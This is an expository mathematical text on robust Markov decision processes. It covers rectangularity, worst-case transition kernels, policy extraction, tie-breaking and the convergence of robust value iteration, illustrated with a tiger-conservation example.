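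The worst case can sometimes be chosen separately for each state and action even when a shared parameter links their transitions. Zouitine and colleagues test their method on a grid with three corridors, where wind knocks the agent back with probability $\alpha$ in the top corridor, $\alpha^3$ in the middle one and $\alpha^6$ in the bottom one. The agent knows only that $\alpha$ is one of 25 values from 0 to 0.5. Although $\alpha$ links all the corridors, their method and robust value iteration converge to the same value. This is probably because the largest $\alpha$ is worst in every corridor, so the separate worst cases all come from the same kernel.

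### Fixed and changing transitions

The theorem above assumes the static model of uncertainty, in which nature picks one kernel and keeps it. The backup also applies to the dynamic model, in which nature picks a new distribution every time the process visits a state.

For discounted losses over an infinite horizon, (s,a)-rectangularity makes the agent's best guarantee $V^*$ whether nature must fix its transition probabilities once or may change them at every step. Nature can make the agent lose at least $V^*$ by using $P^*$ forever, and the policy $\pi^*$ keeps the loss at or below $V^*$ even if nature changes its choice at every step.

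Grand-Clément gives another way to see this. Once the agent has fixed a stationary policy, nature faces its own MDP, in which its actions are the possible distributions and it tries to maximise the agent's loss. An ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that takes the same action on every visit to a state, and for nature such a policy is a fixed kernel.

If nature is fixed, the agent can learn the probabilities by watching. This can help in the better cases, but it can't improve the worst one. With tigers, years of data on unmanaged populations might reveal whether the extinction probability is 0.08 or 0.2. But the guarantee has to hold if it is 0.2, and even a group that knew this from the start could do no better than manage, with an expected loss of 5.78.

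The two models can differ over a finite horizon, because nature's best choice may depend on how many steps remain and a fixed nature can't change its choice. This is why repeating an action in PRISM's two-step task had a lower guarantee when the unknown probability could change between steps. This difference is another case of the shared-probability problem. If each period has its own copy of the states, a fixed nature must use the same distributions in every copy, so the set of kernels is no longer rectangular.

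Discounting limits the difference. Suppose that losses lie between 0 and 1 and that $n$ decisions remain. Against a changing nature, the agent can keep its loss at or below $V^*$, because leaving out the losses after step $n$ can't increase the total. A nature that always uses $P^*$ makes the agent lose at least $V^*$ minus the losses that would have come after step $n$, which total at most $\gamma^n/(1-\gamma)$. The two guarantees therefore differ by at most this amount, which for $\gamma=0.9$ is about 1.2 with 20 steps and 0.05 with 50.

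Researchers have found the same pattern in imprecise Markov chains, which have transition sets but no actions. Vandaele and De Bock (2023), in *Policy Iteration for Sum-Product Inferences*, compare fixed transitions, transitions that vary over time and transitions that may depend on the whole history. For a broad family of quantities, they report that time-varying and history-dependent transitions give the same bounds over any finite horizon. All three kinds give the same bounds in the limit of an infinite horizon if every step multiplies the later terms by a non-negative factor below 1. Discounted loss is the case where that factor is always $\gamma$.

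### What is lost without rectangularity

Without (s,a)-rectangularity, the agent may need memory. In an example from Grand-Clément, restated here in losses, an agent returns to a crossroads every second step and must choose one of two roads. One road is safe and the other gives a loss of 1, discounted by one step. Nature chooses the safe road at the start and never changes it.

An agent without memory can do no better than toss a coin on every visit. With $\gamma=0.9$, its expected loss is $0.5\times0.9/(1-0.81)$, or about 2.37. An agent with memory tosses a coin once, sees what happens and takes the safe road from then on. Its expected loss is $0.5\times0.9=0.45$. The (s,a)-rectangular backup would give 4.74, because it would let nature assign a loss to both roads.

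The set of kernels in this example is s-rectangular, since only the crossroads has uncertain transitions, but it is not convex. Taking its hull would let nature make each road costly with probability one half on every trip. The agent could then learn nothing useful from past trips, so its best guarantee would be 2.37 even with memory. S-rectangularity therefore makes taking the hull harmless if the agent considers only stationary policies, but not in general. Under (s,a)-rectangularity, taking the hull is harmless for all policies.

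An agent can limit how long it uses its memory if it accepts a small extra loss. Following the best history-dependent policy for $n$ steps and any fixed rule afterwards adds at most $\gamma^n/(1-\gamma)$ to the loss when losses lie between 0 and 1. With $\gamma=0.9$, 44 steps are enough to get within 0.1 of the optimum. The policy for those 44 steps may still be hard to find and store.

The best policy may also depend on where the agent starts. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, again restated in losses, only the first step counts, and nature picks one probability $p$ between 0 and 1 that affects two possible starting states. In state C, the best action has expected loss $p$. In state D, the agent can choose a safe action with loss 0 or a gamble with expected loss $1-2p$.

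An agent that knows it will start in D should play safe, because the gamble could lose 1. If it is equally likely to start in C or D, playing safe in D gives a worst case of 0.5, at $p=1$. Choosing the gamble half the time in D gives

$$\tfrac12\big[p+\tfrac12(1-2p)\big]=\tfrac14,$$

whatever $p$ is. The gamble pays off exactly when C is expensive, so it acts as insurance. No single policy is best both for a certain start in D and for the even chance. Under (s,a)-rectangularity this can't happen, because one policy attains $V^*(s)$ from every state at once.

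Computation also becomes harder. Even finding the worst case of one fixed policy can be NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every instance in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size. Grand-Clément adapts a proof by Joel Goh and coauthors that uses Hamiltonian cycles, tours of a graph that visit every vertex once and return to the start.

The proof turns the vertices of a graph into states with only one action. Nature chooses the probabilities of moving along the edges, but the probabilities of moving into each state must add up to 1, as must those of moving out. The agent receives a reward of 1 whenever it is at the starting vertex, so nature lowers the total reward by delaying the agent's returns. With $N$ vertices, the condition on incoming probabilities keeps the average return time at or below $N$ steps. Varying the return time around its average only increases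 the discounted reward, so the total reward is at least $1/(1-\gamma^N)$, with equality only if the agent returns after exactly $N$ steps every time.

Nature can reach that figure only if the graph has a Hamiltonian cycle. Computing the worst case would therefore determine whether such a cycle exists, which is an NP-hard problem. The set of kernels is convex and defined by linear constraints, so its only unusual feature is the condition on incoming probabilities, which links all the states.

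### Could a weaker condition be enough?

In the grid with three corridors, the backup gives the right answer without rectangularity, but a modeller would usually want a method that works for a given set of kernels whatever the payoffs are. Grand-Clément proves that, for a closed set of kernels, the (s,a)-rectangular backup gives the correct value for every choice of payoffs, starting distribution and discount factor exactly when the convex hull of the set is (s,a)-rectangular.

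In outline, the proof sets the discount factor to 0, so that only the first step counts, and takes any losses that depend on the state, the action and the next state. For each state and action, it subtracts a constant so that the worst expected loss is 0. The backup then gives 0 in every state. If that value is correct, no policy can guarantee a negative expected loss, not even one that chooses every action with equal probability from a random starting state. Some kernel must therefore give that policy an expected loss of 0. Since no state-action pair can have a positive expected loss, this kernel must be worst for every pair at once. The same holds for any choice of losses, and only a set whose hull is a product has that property.

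The theorem refers to the hull because a set can contain kernels that do not affect the backup. Suppose two states each have one uncertain probability, which can be 0 or 1. This gives four kernels, the corners of a square. Adding a fifth kernel, with both probabilities equal to one half, means that the set is no longer a product. The backup stays the same because, for a linear loss, some corner of the square is always at least as bad as the midpoint.

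A related theorem applies when there are at least two states and two actions. A closed, convex set of kernels is s-rectangular exactly when, for every choice of payoffs and discount factor, some policy is optimal from every starting state. If the policy must also be deterministic, the set's convex hull must be (s,a)-rectangular, but the set itself need not be convex.

These results are less restrictive than they may sound. They allow payoffs that depend on the next state, unlike the loss $L(s,a)$ in the tiger example. Grand-Clément notes that several non-rectangular models keep some of the good properties when payoffs don't depend on the next state. For a single problem with known payoffs, the only requirement is that the separate worst cases can all occur together in one model from the credal set.

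In *Set-based Value Operators for Non-stationary and Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, Li, Adjé and colleagues (2022) replace rectangularity with a weaker "containment" condition. They apply a Bellman update with every parameter in the uncertainty set and track the resulting set of values. Repeating this leads to a set that further updates leave unchanged. Containment ensures that this final set includes its own extremes, so one member is worst in every state at once. They show that a policy with the best worst case exists under this condition.

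### Plans that the agent will still want to follow

Backward induction assumes that the plan an agent judges best for the remaining steps when it reaches them is also part of the plan it judged best at the start. Decision theorists call this dynamic consistency. It holds automatically for an agent with a single probability distribution but can fail for one with a set of distributions.

In the process with one shared $p$, the agent can now pay 0.5 at B to stop the process safely. Before the process starts, the plan to run the risk at B has a worst case of 0.16, while the plan to pay there has a worst case of $0.8\times0.5=0.4$, because the process is most likely to reach B when $p=0.8$. The agent therefore plans to run the risk.

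When the process reaches B, both values of $p$ are still possible, and running the risk has a worst-case loss of 0.8. The agent therefore pays 0.5 instead, even though the original plan already allowed for everything it has learned. Viewed from A, this switch raises the worst-case loss from 0.16 to 0.4.

A Bayesian who began with equal weights on the two values would not change plans. Reaching B is four times as likely under $p=0.8$ as under $p=0.2$, so the weight on 0.8 rises to 80 per cent and the expected loss from taking the risk is 0.32. The agent with a set of distributions ignores this evidence because arriving at B rules out neither value.

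The economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider addressed this problem in their 2003 paper *Recursive Multiple-Priors*. Their agent has a set of prior distributions over entire histories, updates each one by Bayes' rule and judges plans by the worst case. They avoid reversals by requiring the set to be rectangular: if it contains two priors, it must also contain the combination that takes its beliefs about the next step from one and its beliefs about what follows from the other. The agent can then compute a worst case one step at a time. For a two-step loss $\ell$ and an intermediate state $s_1$,

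$$\max_{P}E_P[\ell]\;\le\;\max_{P}E_P\Big[\max_{P'}E_{P'}[\ell\mid s_1]\Big],$$

and rectangularity turns the inequality into an equality. Without the option to pay, the left side is 0.16 and the right side is 0.64 in the shared-probability example.

Adding the missing combinations makes the agent consistent, but it would then have to treat "0.8 at A and 0.2 at B" as a real possibility. With the option to pay, it would plan from the start to pay at B and accept a worst case of 0.4. Whether that is better than committing at A and sticking to it depends on whether the agent can bind itself. If it can, the argument for adding combinations it knows to be false is weak.

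The same equality underlies the infra-Bayesian proof that every supra-MDP with finitely many states and actions has a stationary optimal policy. The proof splits the upper expectation of the total loss into an outer one over the first $n$ steps and an inner one over everything that follows. Given the history up to step $n$, the earlier losses are constants, so the inner expectation only involves the future. Switching at step $n$ to the policy that is best for the current state can't raise the inner expectation after any history, so it can't raise the total either. Making this switch at steps 0, 1, 2 and so on gives, in the limit, an optimal policy that depends only on the current state.

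The split works because a supra-MDP lets nature choose its response to each history independently. When the probability is shared, switching to the action that looks best at B is a mistake because it raises the worst case to 0.4.

Troffaes (2004), in *Learning and Optimal Control of Imprecise Markov Decision Processes by Dynamic Programming*, keeps the shared parameter and changes the definition of optimality instead. He rules out a plan only if another plan is better for every possible value of the parameter, by some positive margin. Under this definition, he proves that a plan that is optimal from one step onward is also optimal from the next step onward, given three conditions:

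- Once the parameter is known, the transition probabilities are exact.
- The agent knows only that the parameter lies in some set, and its actions don't affect the parameter.
- The lower probability of every next state is above 0. (Otherwise a plan could be careless in a state that the process might never reach and still count as optimal at the start.)

His definition removes the reversal in the example. At A, the expected loss from planning to pay at B is 0.1 if $p=0.2$ and 0.4 if $p=0.8$, while the expected loss from planning to run the risk is 0.16 in both cases. Neither plan is better for both values of $p$, and this is still true once the agent is at B. Both plans therefore remain optimal, so the agent never has to change its mind, but the definition gives no way to choose between them.

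Troffaes designed this approach for an agent that learns as it acts. After $N$ transitions out of a state under some action, $n$ of them to a particular next state, his model gives that next state a probability of

$$\frac{s\theta+n}{s+N}.$$

Here $s$ is a constant that controls the speed of learning, and $\theta$ is the unknown prior probability. Since $\theta$ lies between 0 and 1, the range of possible values is at most $s/(s+N)$ wide. With $s=2$, the width is at most 0.1 after 18 transitions. But the probabilities now depend on everything the agent has observed, so his algorithm has to work through all possible histories instead of all states. The number of histories grows exponentially with the length of the plan.

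## How is a policy read off the values?

One more backup turns the values from robust value iteration into a policy. For each state and action, the conservation group computes $Q(s,a)$, the immediate loss plus the discounted worst-case value of the next state. The greedy policy takes an action with the smallest $Q(s,a)$ in each state, or the largest if the agent maximises rewards. At the limit values of 10 and 5.78, managing living tigers has a $Q$ value of 5.78 and doing nothing has 5.96, so the greedy policy is to manage them. In the extinct state both actions have a $Q$ value of 10, so a greedy policy may take either.

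A program can skip the extra backup if it records the best action in each state during the last sweep. The resulting policy is greedy for the values from before that sweep, not the updated ones.

It matters that the greedy policy is good in every state, even states the agent may never reach. Grand-Clément illustrates this with an agent that enters one of two rooms, each with a winning and a losing action. One policy goes to the first room and wins there, but would lose in the second. Another does the reverse. Each policy always wins, but an agent that tosses a coin between them at every step loses half the time, because it may combine one policy's choice of room with the other's action. Greedy policies for the exact values can be mixed safely, since every action they might take is optimal in its state.

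### One fixed action per state

For (s,a)-rectangular sets, some policy that assigns a single fixed action to each state is optimal. The greedy policy for the exact values $V^*$ is one such policy. The two-part proof in the previous section shows that it guarantees $V^*(s)$ from every state $s$, and that no policy can guarantee a lower value, even with memory or randomisation.

The infra-Bayesian proof for supra-MDPs instead relies on the fact, explained in the previous section, that switching at any step to the policy that is best for the current state can't raise the worst-case loss. For each state $s$, let $\sigma_s$ be a policy that is optimal for an agent starting there. This policy may depend on the whole history, so it could take different actions on different visits to the same state.

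Repeated switching removes this dependence. The agent takes the first action of $\sigma_{s_0}$, switches to $\sigma_{s_1}$ and takes its first action, and so on forever. Its action then depends only on the current state.

A policy that has switched at each of the first $n$ steps is still optimal, and it agrees with the limiting policy over those steps. If losses lie between 0 and 1, their total discounted losses differ by at most $\gamma^n/(1-\gamma)$. This bound goes to 0 as $n$ grows, so the limiting policy is also optimal.

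In the tiger example, switching to the optimal policy earlier lowers the worst-case loss. If the group plans to do nothing for three years and manage from then on, the worst-case loss is 6.19. Switching after two years lowers it to 6.09, after one year to 5.96, and immediately to 5.78.

This proof considers only deterministic policies, so it doesn't rule out that an agent could do better by randomising. The earlier comparison of $Q$ values does rule this out for separate transition sets. The proof also assumes that the policies $\sigma_s$ are given, without showing how to find them. Once the agent has the values, it can find these policies by greedy extraction.

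### What an error in the values costs

In practice the agent stops after finitely many sweeps and has only an estimate $V$. Suppose the estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of $V^*$ in every state. Grand-Clément states that the worst-case loss of the greedy policy is then at most

$$\frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

above the optimum, whichever state the agent starts in.

To derive the bound, write $BV$ for the result of one sweep and $B_\pi V$ for the result when the agent has to follow $\pi$ but nature still picks the worst distribution. If $\pi$ is greedy for $V$, then $B_\pi V=BV$. Let $V^\pi$ be the worst-case loss of $\pi$, which satisfies $V^\pi=B_\pi V^\pi$. Changing the estimates by at most $\varepsilon$ changes any expected value by at most $\varepsilon$, and therefore changes the result of either backup by at most $\gamma\varepsilon$. Now split the loss of $\pi$ above the optimum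 into three differences:

$$V^\pi-V^*=(B_\pi V^\pi-B_\pi V^*)+(B_\pi V^*-B_\pi V)+(BV-BV^*).$$

If $\delta$ is the largest value of $V^\pi-V^*$ in any state, the first difference is at most $\gamma\delta$ and the others are at most $\gamma\varepsilon$ each. So $\delta\le\gamma\delta+2\gamma\varepsilon$, and solving for $\delta$ gives the bound.

The factor of 2 appears because the estimate can be too high for the right action and too low for the wrong one. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ appears because the agent can repeat its mistake at every step. Both factors can be reached in the same problem. For example, suppose an agent can either stay where it is for another step at a cost of $2\gamma\varepsilon$, or move at no cost to a state where all later costs are zero. The true value of both states is 0. If the estimate is $-\varepsilon$ for the current state and $+\varepsilon$ for the other, both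 actions have a $Q$ value of $\gamma\varepsilon$. A greedy policy may therefore stay forever, at a total cost of exactly $2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$.

But the bound is often far too pessimistic. With $\gamma=0.9$ it is $18\varepsilon$. After five sweeps from zero, the estimate for extinct tigers is 4.1 instead of 10, so $\varepsilon$ is about 5.9 and the bound is about 106, which is uninformative because no total loss can exceed 10. Yet the greedy policy for these values already chooses to manage, which is optimal. Both estimates are much too low, but the choice depends only on their difference, because adding the same constant to every value never changes a greedy policy. The difference has to exceed 2.78 and is already 2.88.

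After enough iterations, the greedy policy must be exactly right. An error of $\varepsilon$ in the values moves each $Q$ value by at most $\gamma\varepsilon$, so it can't change the best action if that action leads by more than $2\gamma\varepsilon$. Managing leads by 0.18 at the limit, so any estimate within 0.1 of the true values gives the right policy.

The estimate is not a guarantee for the greedy policy. After five sweeps, the estimate for living tigers is 1.2, but the greedy policy's worst-case loss is 5.78. Checking the estimate only in the starting state is also not enough, because an error in another state can change the greedy policy. Suppose the group has the exact value of 5.78 for living tigers but puts extinction at 8 instead of 10. The difference between the two values is then only 2.22, so the greedy policy does nothing, and its worst-case loss is 6.43. Grand-Clément has a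 similar example in which the value of the starting state is exact, but an error elsewhere creates a tie that can halve the agent's reward.

### A worst case with a gap in it

A transition kernel can be the worst one for the chosen policy and still have a different optimal policy. If the group saves that kernel along with the policy, ordinary planning software may return a different policy when run on it, and the kernel may not explain the decision.

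The policy of managing every year never leaves the tigers unmanaged, so its loss is 5.78 whatever the extinction probability for doing nothing, from 0.08 to 0.2. A program that searches for a worst kernel for this policy may therefore fill the unused entry with the first number on its list, say 0.08, and the resulting kernel is a correct worst case.

The group now solves the ordinary MDP with this kernel. The best reply is to do nothing, with an expected loss of 4.19. The true worst-case loss of doing nothing is 6.43, so the group has replaced the best policy with a worse one while believing it has improved on the guarantee. The group can detect this mistake because no policy can have a worst-case loss below 5.78. If the best reply to a supposed worst kernel has a lower loss than that, the kernel is the wrong one to plan against.

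| Recorded probability for doing nothing | Best reply to that kernel | Expected loss in that kernel | True worst-case loss of the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | do nothing | 4.19 | 6.43 |
| 0.14 | do nothing | 5.58 | 6.43 |
| 0.20 | manage | 5.78 | 5.78 |

The same gap can make a program cycle if it lets the agent and nature reply to each other in turn. Against "manage", nature may choose 0.08. The agent then switches to doing nothing, nature switches to 0.2, and the agent goes back to managing. If ties always go to 0.08, these steps repeat forever.

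The remedy is to record the worst distribution for every action, including those the policy doesn't take. This gives the kernel $P^*$ from the previous section, which for the tigers has 0.2 in the entry for doing nothing. Under (s,a)-rectangularity, the ordinary MDP with kernel $P^*$ has the same $Q$ values as the robust MDP, so it has the same greedy actions. Recording these distributions takes no extra work, because the backup has to find them anyway to compare the actions. Robust policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it, also avoids the endless loop, because its improvement step finds the worst distribution again for every action.

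Grand-Clément describes the general case in terms of games. At least one of the worst kernels for an optimal policy also minimises the best return the agent could get against it, but the others may not. Likewise, in ordinary zero-sum games, a best reply to an equilibrium strategy isn't always an equilibrium strategy itself.

### When tossing a coin helps

All of this changes when nature's choices are tied across the actions of one state, as s-rectangular sets allow. The agent may then need to randomise, and the backup has to let it choose a probability $\pi(a\mid s)$ for each action:

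$$V_{\text{new}}(s)=\min_{\pi(\cdot\mid s)}\;\max_{P_s\in\mathcal P_s}\;\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\Big[L(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P_s(s'\mid a)V(s')\Big].$$

Nature now picks one member of $\mathcal P_s$, which sets the distributions for all actions together. The policy for state $s$ is the set of action probabilities that attains the minimum. Grand-Clément shows that if the sets are closed and convex, a stationary policy read off the exact values in this way is optimal among all policies.

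The crossroads from the previous section shows the difference. In its original form it has rewards, and the good road pays 1. The first road turns out to be good with probability $p$ and the second with probability $1-p$. This time nature may pick any $p$ from 0 to 1. An agent that takes the first road with probability $x$ finds the good road with probability

$$xp+(1-x)(1-p).$$

With $\gamma=0.9$, the expected total is this probability times 4.74, the total for finding the good road on every trip. If the agent always takes the first road, nature picks $p=0$ and the total is 0. If it always takes the second, nature picks $p=1$ and the total is again 0. Choosing by a fair coin makes the probability one half for every $p$, which guarantees a total of 2.37. For any other $x$, the guaranteed total is 4.74 times the smaller of $x$ and $1-x$, so the fair coin is the best choice.

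Tossing a coin helps because nature can only make one road worse by making the other better. It would not help if nature picked $p$ after seeing how the coin landed, or if a single choice by nature were worst for every action. For example, if poor connectivity raised the extinction risk of both managed and unmanaged tigers, the group would gain nothing by randomising.

Saving the complete worst kernel no longer recovers the policy either. At the crossroads, nature's best choice is $p=0.5$, and every policy earns 2.37 against it. Every policy is therefore a best reply to this kernel, and an ordinary planner could return "always take the first road", which guarantees only 0. The agent has to save the action probabilities themselves.

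Those probabilities can be irrational, so a computer that works with fractions can only approximate them. This happens even in another of Grand-Clément's examples with just two states, two actions, rewards of 0 or 1 and a discount factor of one half, where the only optimal policy takes one action with probability $\sqrt3-1$, about 0.73. If nature's choice in a state has $d$ independent parameters, mixing at most $d+1$ actions is enough. For example, at a crossroads with ten roads whose prospects all depend linearly on a single $p$, the policy needs to mix at most two.

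*Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2026) gives a reason to accept these complications. It argues that s-rectangular sets are less conservative and typically lead to better policies, for example when the sets come from data. The paper studies sets that limit the total deviation from the estimated probabilities across all actions in a state. If nature uses much of this total to make one action look very bad, less remains for the others. An (s,a)-rectangular set with the same limit for each action would let nature make all of them look very bad at once.

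### Choosing among equally robust policies

Greedy extraction has no rule for breaking ties. Suppose that managing the tigers cost 0.45 a year instead of 0.35. Its total loss would then be 6.43 whatever the extinction probability, the same as the worst-case loss from doing nothing. Both policies would be robustly optimal, but doing nothing would have a lower expected loss for every extinction probability below 0.2, and a loss of only 4.19 if the probability were 0.08. A group that breaks the tie by taking the first action on the list could easily pay for protection that never reduces its expected total loss.

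*Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) proposes a rule for such ties. One policy strictly dominates another if it does at least as well under every kernel in the set and better under at least one. A policy is best-effort if no other policy strictly dominates it. The paper recommends a policy that is both robustly optimal and best-effort, which in the modified tiger example means doing nothing.

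Their own example has two states. The agent earns 1 per step in the second state and nothing in the first. From the first state, one action reaches the second with probability $\xi$ and the other with probability $2\xi$, where nature picks $\xi$ between 0 and 0.5. The worst case is $\xi=0$, which leaves the agent stuck with a total of 0 whatever it does, so every policy is robustly optimal. But the second action is better for every other $\xi$. At $\xi=0.5$ and $\gamma=0.9$, it earns about 6.2 from the first state, against 4.5 for the first action. (The caption of their figure names the wrong policy as best-effort, but the text and the formulas agree on this one.)

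A robustly optimal best-effort policy always exists for the s-rectangular sets considered here. If one policy dominates another, its worst case is at least as good, so replacing a robustly optimal policy with one that dominates it preserves the worst-case guarantee. One way to show that some robustly optimal policy is not strictly dominated is to put a prior on the kernels that gives some weight to every part of the set, and take the robustly optimal policy with the best average value. Any policy that strictly dominated it would also be robustly optimal and have a better average, which is impossible. This proves existence but is a poor way to compute the policy, because optimising an average over fixed, unknown kernels is hard in general.

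Abate and colleagues instead narrow down the candidates in stages:

1. Run robust value iteration and keep every robustly optimal policy. If there is only one, it is best-effort.
2. Among those that remain, keep the policies with the best result under the most favourable kernel. This takes a second value iteration, restricted to the actions that survived the first stage. Again, a single survivor is best-effort.
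3. If there are still ties, take any remaining policy and find its worst and best kernels. In each state, keep the actions whose value rises fastest as nature's choice starts to move from the worst kernel towards the best.
4. If that isn't enough, keep the actions whose value falls most slowly as nature's choice moves back from the best kernel.

The last two stages work because the value in a state is a ratio of two linear functions when that state's probabilities move along a straight line and everything else stays fixed. The values at both ends and the slope at one end determine this ratio, so two policies that tie on all three have the same value everywhere along the line. To extend this to the whole set, the main theorem requires the line to pass through the interior of nature's set in each state, unless that set has only one member. The authors treat the remaining cases separately.

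They tested the method on grids where an agent tries to reach a goal in as few steps as possible but sometimes slips and stays put. Each direction has two actions, one with a fixed probability of slipping and one with a range of probabilities whose upper end is that fixed value. Both have the same worst case, but only the action with the range can turn out better. On a grid with 10,000 states, PRISM chose the better action in 21 per cent of states when the model listed it second and 85 per cent when the model listed it first. Adding the second stage raised this to 100 per cent in every test. The running time roughly doubled on the smallest grid, from 2 to 4 seconds, but rose by about 11 per cent on the largest.

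In a separate test with s-rectangular sets and up to 900 states, comparing slopes also found the better action everywhere and usually added less than 10 per cent to the running time. The added share may be larger for much larger models, because the paper's worst-case bound on the time for this stage grows with the fourth power of the number of states, while the time for a sweep over finite transition sets grows only with the square.

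These grids are designed to have a tie in every direction, so the experiments show that the method resolves ties but not how often ties occur in practice. The experiments also count how often the policy takes the better action, but they don't measure how many steps it saves.

The best-effort criterion can also leave more than one policy to choose from. If one robustly optimal policy does better under mild conditions and another under moderate ones, neither dominates the other. The second stage chooses between them optimistically, by picking the one with the best result under the most favourable kernel.

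A more serious limitation is that the rule applies only to exact ties. If managing cost 0.449 a year, its worst-case loss would be about 0.006 below that of doing nothing. The group would have to manage, although doing nothing could save it more than 2.2 if the extinction probability were 0.08. Minimising regret, the gap between a policy's loss and the best possible loss under the same kernel, would allow such trades, but the chosen policy may not have the best worst-case guarantee. Abate and colleagues suggest extending their method to policies that are nearly optimal in the worst case. Any implementation must handle near-ties anyway, because after finitely many sweeps a small difference between two $Q$ values may be estimation error.

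## Do repeated backups converge, and how many are needed?

With a discount factor below 1, repeated sweeps converge to the robust values from any initial guess, and a planner can calculate in advance how many sweeps a given accuracy takes. Both facts follow from a proof that every sweep brings any two estimates closer together. The proof fails without a discount, and a program can then stop and report a guaranteed success probability of 1 when the true one is 0.

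### Why every sweep brings estimates closer

As before, $BV$ is the result of one sweep. It gives each state the smallest of its $Q$ values, where $Q(s,a)$ is $L(s,a)$ plus $\gamma$ times the worst expected value of $V$ at the next state. The proof needs two properties of $B$. The first is monotonicity: raising the inputs never lowers the outputs. Suppose $U(s)\le V(s)$ in every state. Then for any distribution $p$ in $T(s,a)$,

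$$\sum_{s'}p(s')U(s')\;\le\;\sum_{s'}p(s')V(s')\;\le\;\max_{q\in T(s,a)}\sum_{s'}q(s')V(s').$$

The left inequality holds because probabilities are never negative, so replacing each $U(s')$ with a number at least as large can't lower the sum. The right one holds because a maximum is at least as large as every value it is taken over. Both hold for every $p$ in $T(s,a)$, including the worst one for $U$, so the worst expected value under $U$ is no higher than the worst one under $V$. Multiplying by $\gamma$ and adding $L(s,a)$ preserves the order, so every action's $Q$ value is no higher under $U$ than under $V$. This includes the action that is best under $V$, and the best action under $U$ has a $Q$ value under $U$ at least as low as that action's. Hence $BU(s)\le BV(s)$.

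The other property concerns constants. Adding $c$ to the value of every state raises every expected value by exactly $c$, because probabilities add up to 1. All $Q$ values then rise by $\gamma c$, and so does the smallest of them:

$$B(V+c)=BV+\gamma c.$$

Let $\|U-V\|$ stand for the largest difference between $U$ and $V$ in any state, ignoring its sign, and call this number $d$. Then $U\le V+d$ in every state, and the two properties give

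$$BU\;\le\;B(V+d)\;=\;BV+\gamma d.$$

The same argument with $U$ and $V$ swapped gives $BV\le BU+\gamma d$. The two results therefore differ by at most $\gamma d$ in any state:

$$\|BU-BV\|\le\gamma\,\|U-V\|.$$

Mathematicians call a map with this property a contraction. At $\gamma=0.9$, each sweep shrinks the largest difference between two estimates by at least 10%.

The proof does not require the transition sets to be convex. Grand-Clément points out that the more general backup, in which the agent may randomise, is a contraction even without rectangularity. Rectangularity affects only whether the limit is the true worst case, so convergence is not evidence that the model suits the method.

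The contraction property also implies that there is exactly one limit. Let $V_t$ be the estimate after $t$ sweeps, and suppose the first sweep changes no value by more than $c$. The second then changes no value by more than $\gamma c$, the third by no more than $\gamma^2c$, and so on. The changes after sweep $t$ add up to at most $\gamma^t c/(1-\gamma)$, which goes to 0 as $t$ grows, so each state's value converges to a limit $V^*(s)$. A further sweep leaves $V^*$ unchanged, because as $t$ grows in $V_{t+1}=BV_t$, the left side approaches $V^*$ and the right side approaches $BV^*$.

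There can't be another fixed point. If two fixed points differed by $d$, a sweep would leave the difference at $d$ and also reduce it to at most $\gamma d$, which is possible only if $d=0$.

### How many sweeps are enough?

Comparing $V_t$ with $V^*$, which a sweep doesn't change, gives the error after $t$ sweeps:

$$\|V_t-V^*\|\le\gamma^t\,\|V_0-V^*\|.$$

If losses lie between 0 and 1, every robust value lies between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$. Starting from 0, the initial error is therefore at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, and an error of at most $\varepsilon$ is certain once $\gamma^t/(1-\gamma)\le\varepsilon$, that is, once

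$$t\;\ge\;\frac{\ln\big(1/(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))\big)}{\ln(1/\gamma)}.$$

| Target error | Sweeps at γ = 0.9 | Sweeps at γ = 0.99 | Sweeps at γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 44 | 688 | 9,206 |
| 0.01 | 66 | 917 | 11,508 |
| 0.001 | 88 | 1,146 | 13,809 |

The number of sweeps grows slowly with the required accuracy but quickly as the discount factor $\gamma$ approaches 1. Each additional decimal place takes about 22 more sweeps at $\gamma=0.9$, while raising $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the number of sweeps by at least 13. A better initial guess helps little. At $\gamma=0.9$, starting from 5 in every state instead of 0 halves the largest possible initial error but only reduces the number of sweeps from 88 to 81.

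The tiger example needs all 88 sweeps. The extinct state's value after $t$ sweeps is exactly $10\times0.9^t$ below its limit of 10, so the general bound can't be lower. Grand-Clément gives a simpler formula for ordinary MDPs that replaces $1/\ln(1/\gamma)$ with the slightly larger $1/(1-\gamma)$. It applies here too because it depends only on the contraction property. For an error of 0.001, it gives 93 sweeps at $\gamma=0.9$ and 1,152 at $\gamma=0.99$.

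A planner doesn't have to fix the number of sweeps in advance. The last change also bounds the remaining error:

$$\|V_t-V^*\|\;\le\;\gamma\,\|V_{t-1}-V^*\|\;\le\;\gamma\,\big(\|V_{t-1}-V_t\|+\|V_t-V^*\|\big).$$

The first step is the contraction property. The second holds because the distance from $V_{t-1}$ to $V^*$ can't exceed the length of a detour through $V_t$. Moving the terms with $V_t-V^*$ to one side and dividing by $1-\gamma$ gives

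$$\|V_t-V^*\|\;\le\;\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\|V_t-V_{t-1}\|.$$

For an error of 0.001 at $\gamma=0.9$, the group can stop once no value changes by more than 0.001/9, or about 0.00011. (Grand-Clément's version of the test bounds the error of the values from before the last sweep, so it has $1/(1-\gamma)$ in place of $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$.)

Stopping as soon as the last change falls below the target can leave the error well above the target. In the tiger example, this would mean stopping at sweep 67, when the error is still 0.0086, almost nine times the target. At $\gamma=0.99$ the error can be 99 times the last change.

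A planner can do better by looking at the smallest change as well as the largest. Suppose that the last sweep raised every value by at least $m$ and at most $M$. By monotonicity and the rule for constants, the next sweep raises every value by at least $\gamma m$ and at most $\gamma M$, and so on. Adding up all the future changes gives

$$V_t(s)+\frac{\gamma m}{1-\gamma}\;\le\;V^*(s)\;\le\;V_t(s)+\frac{\gamma M}{1-\gamma}.$$

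The sixth sweep of the tiger example raises the extant value by 0.384 and the extinct value by 0.590. These increases already show that the extant value will converge to between 5.06 and 6.91, although the current estimate is only 1.60. Using the midpoint of such bounds as the estimate guarantees an error of at most 0.001 after 47 sweeps instead of 88. It takes fewer sweeps because the gap between the two states' values settles faster than the values themselves.

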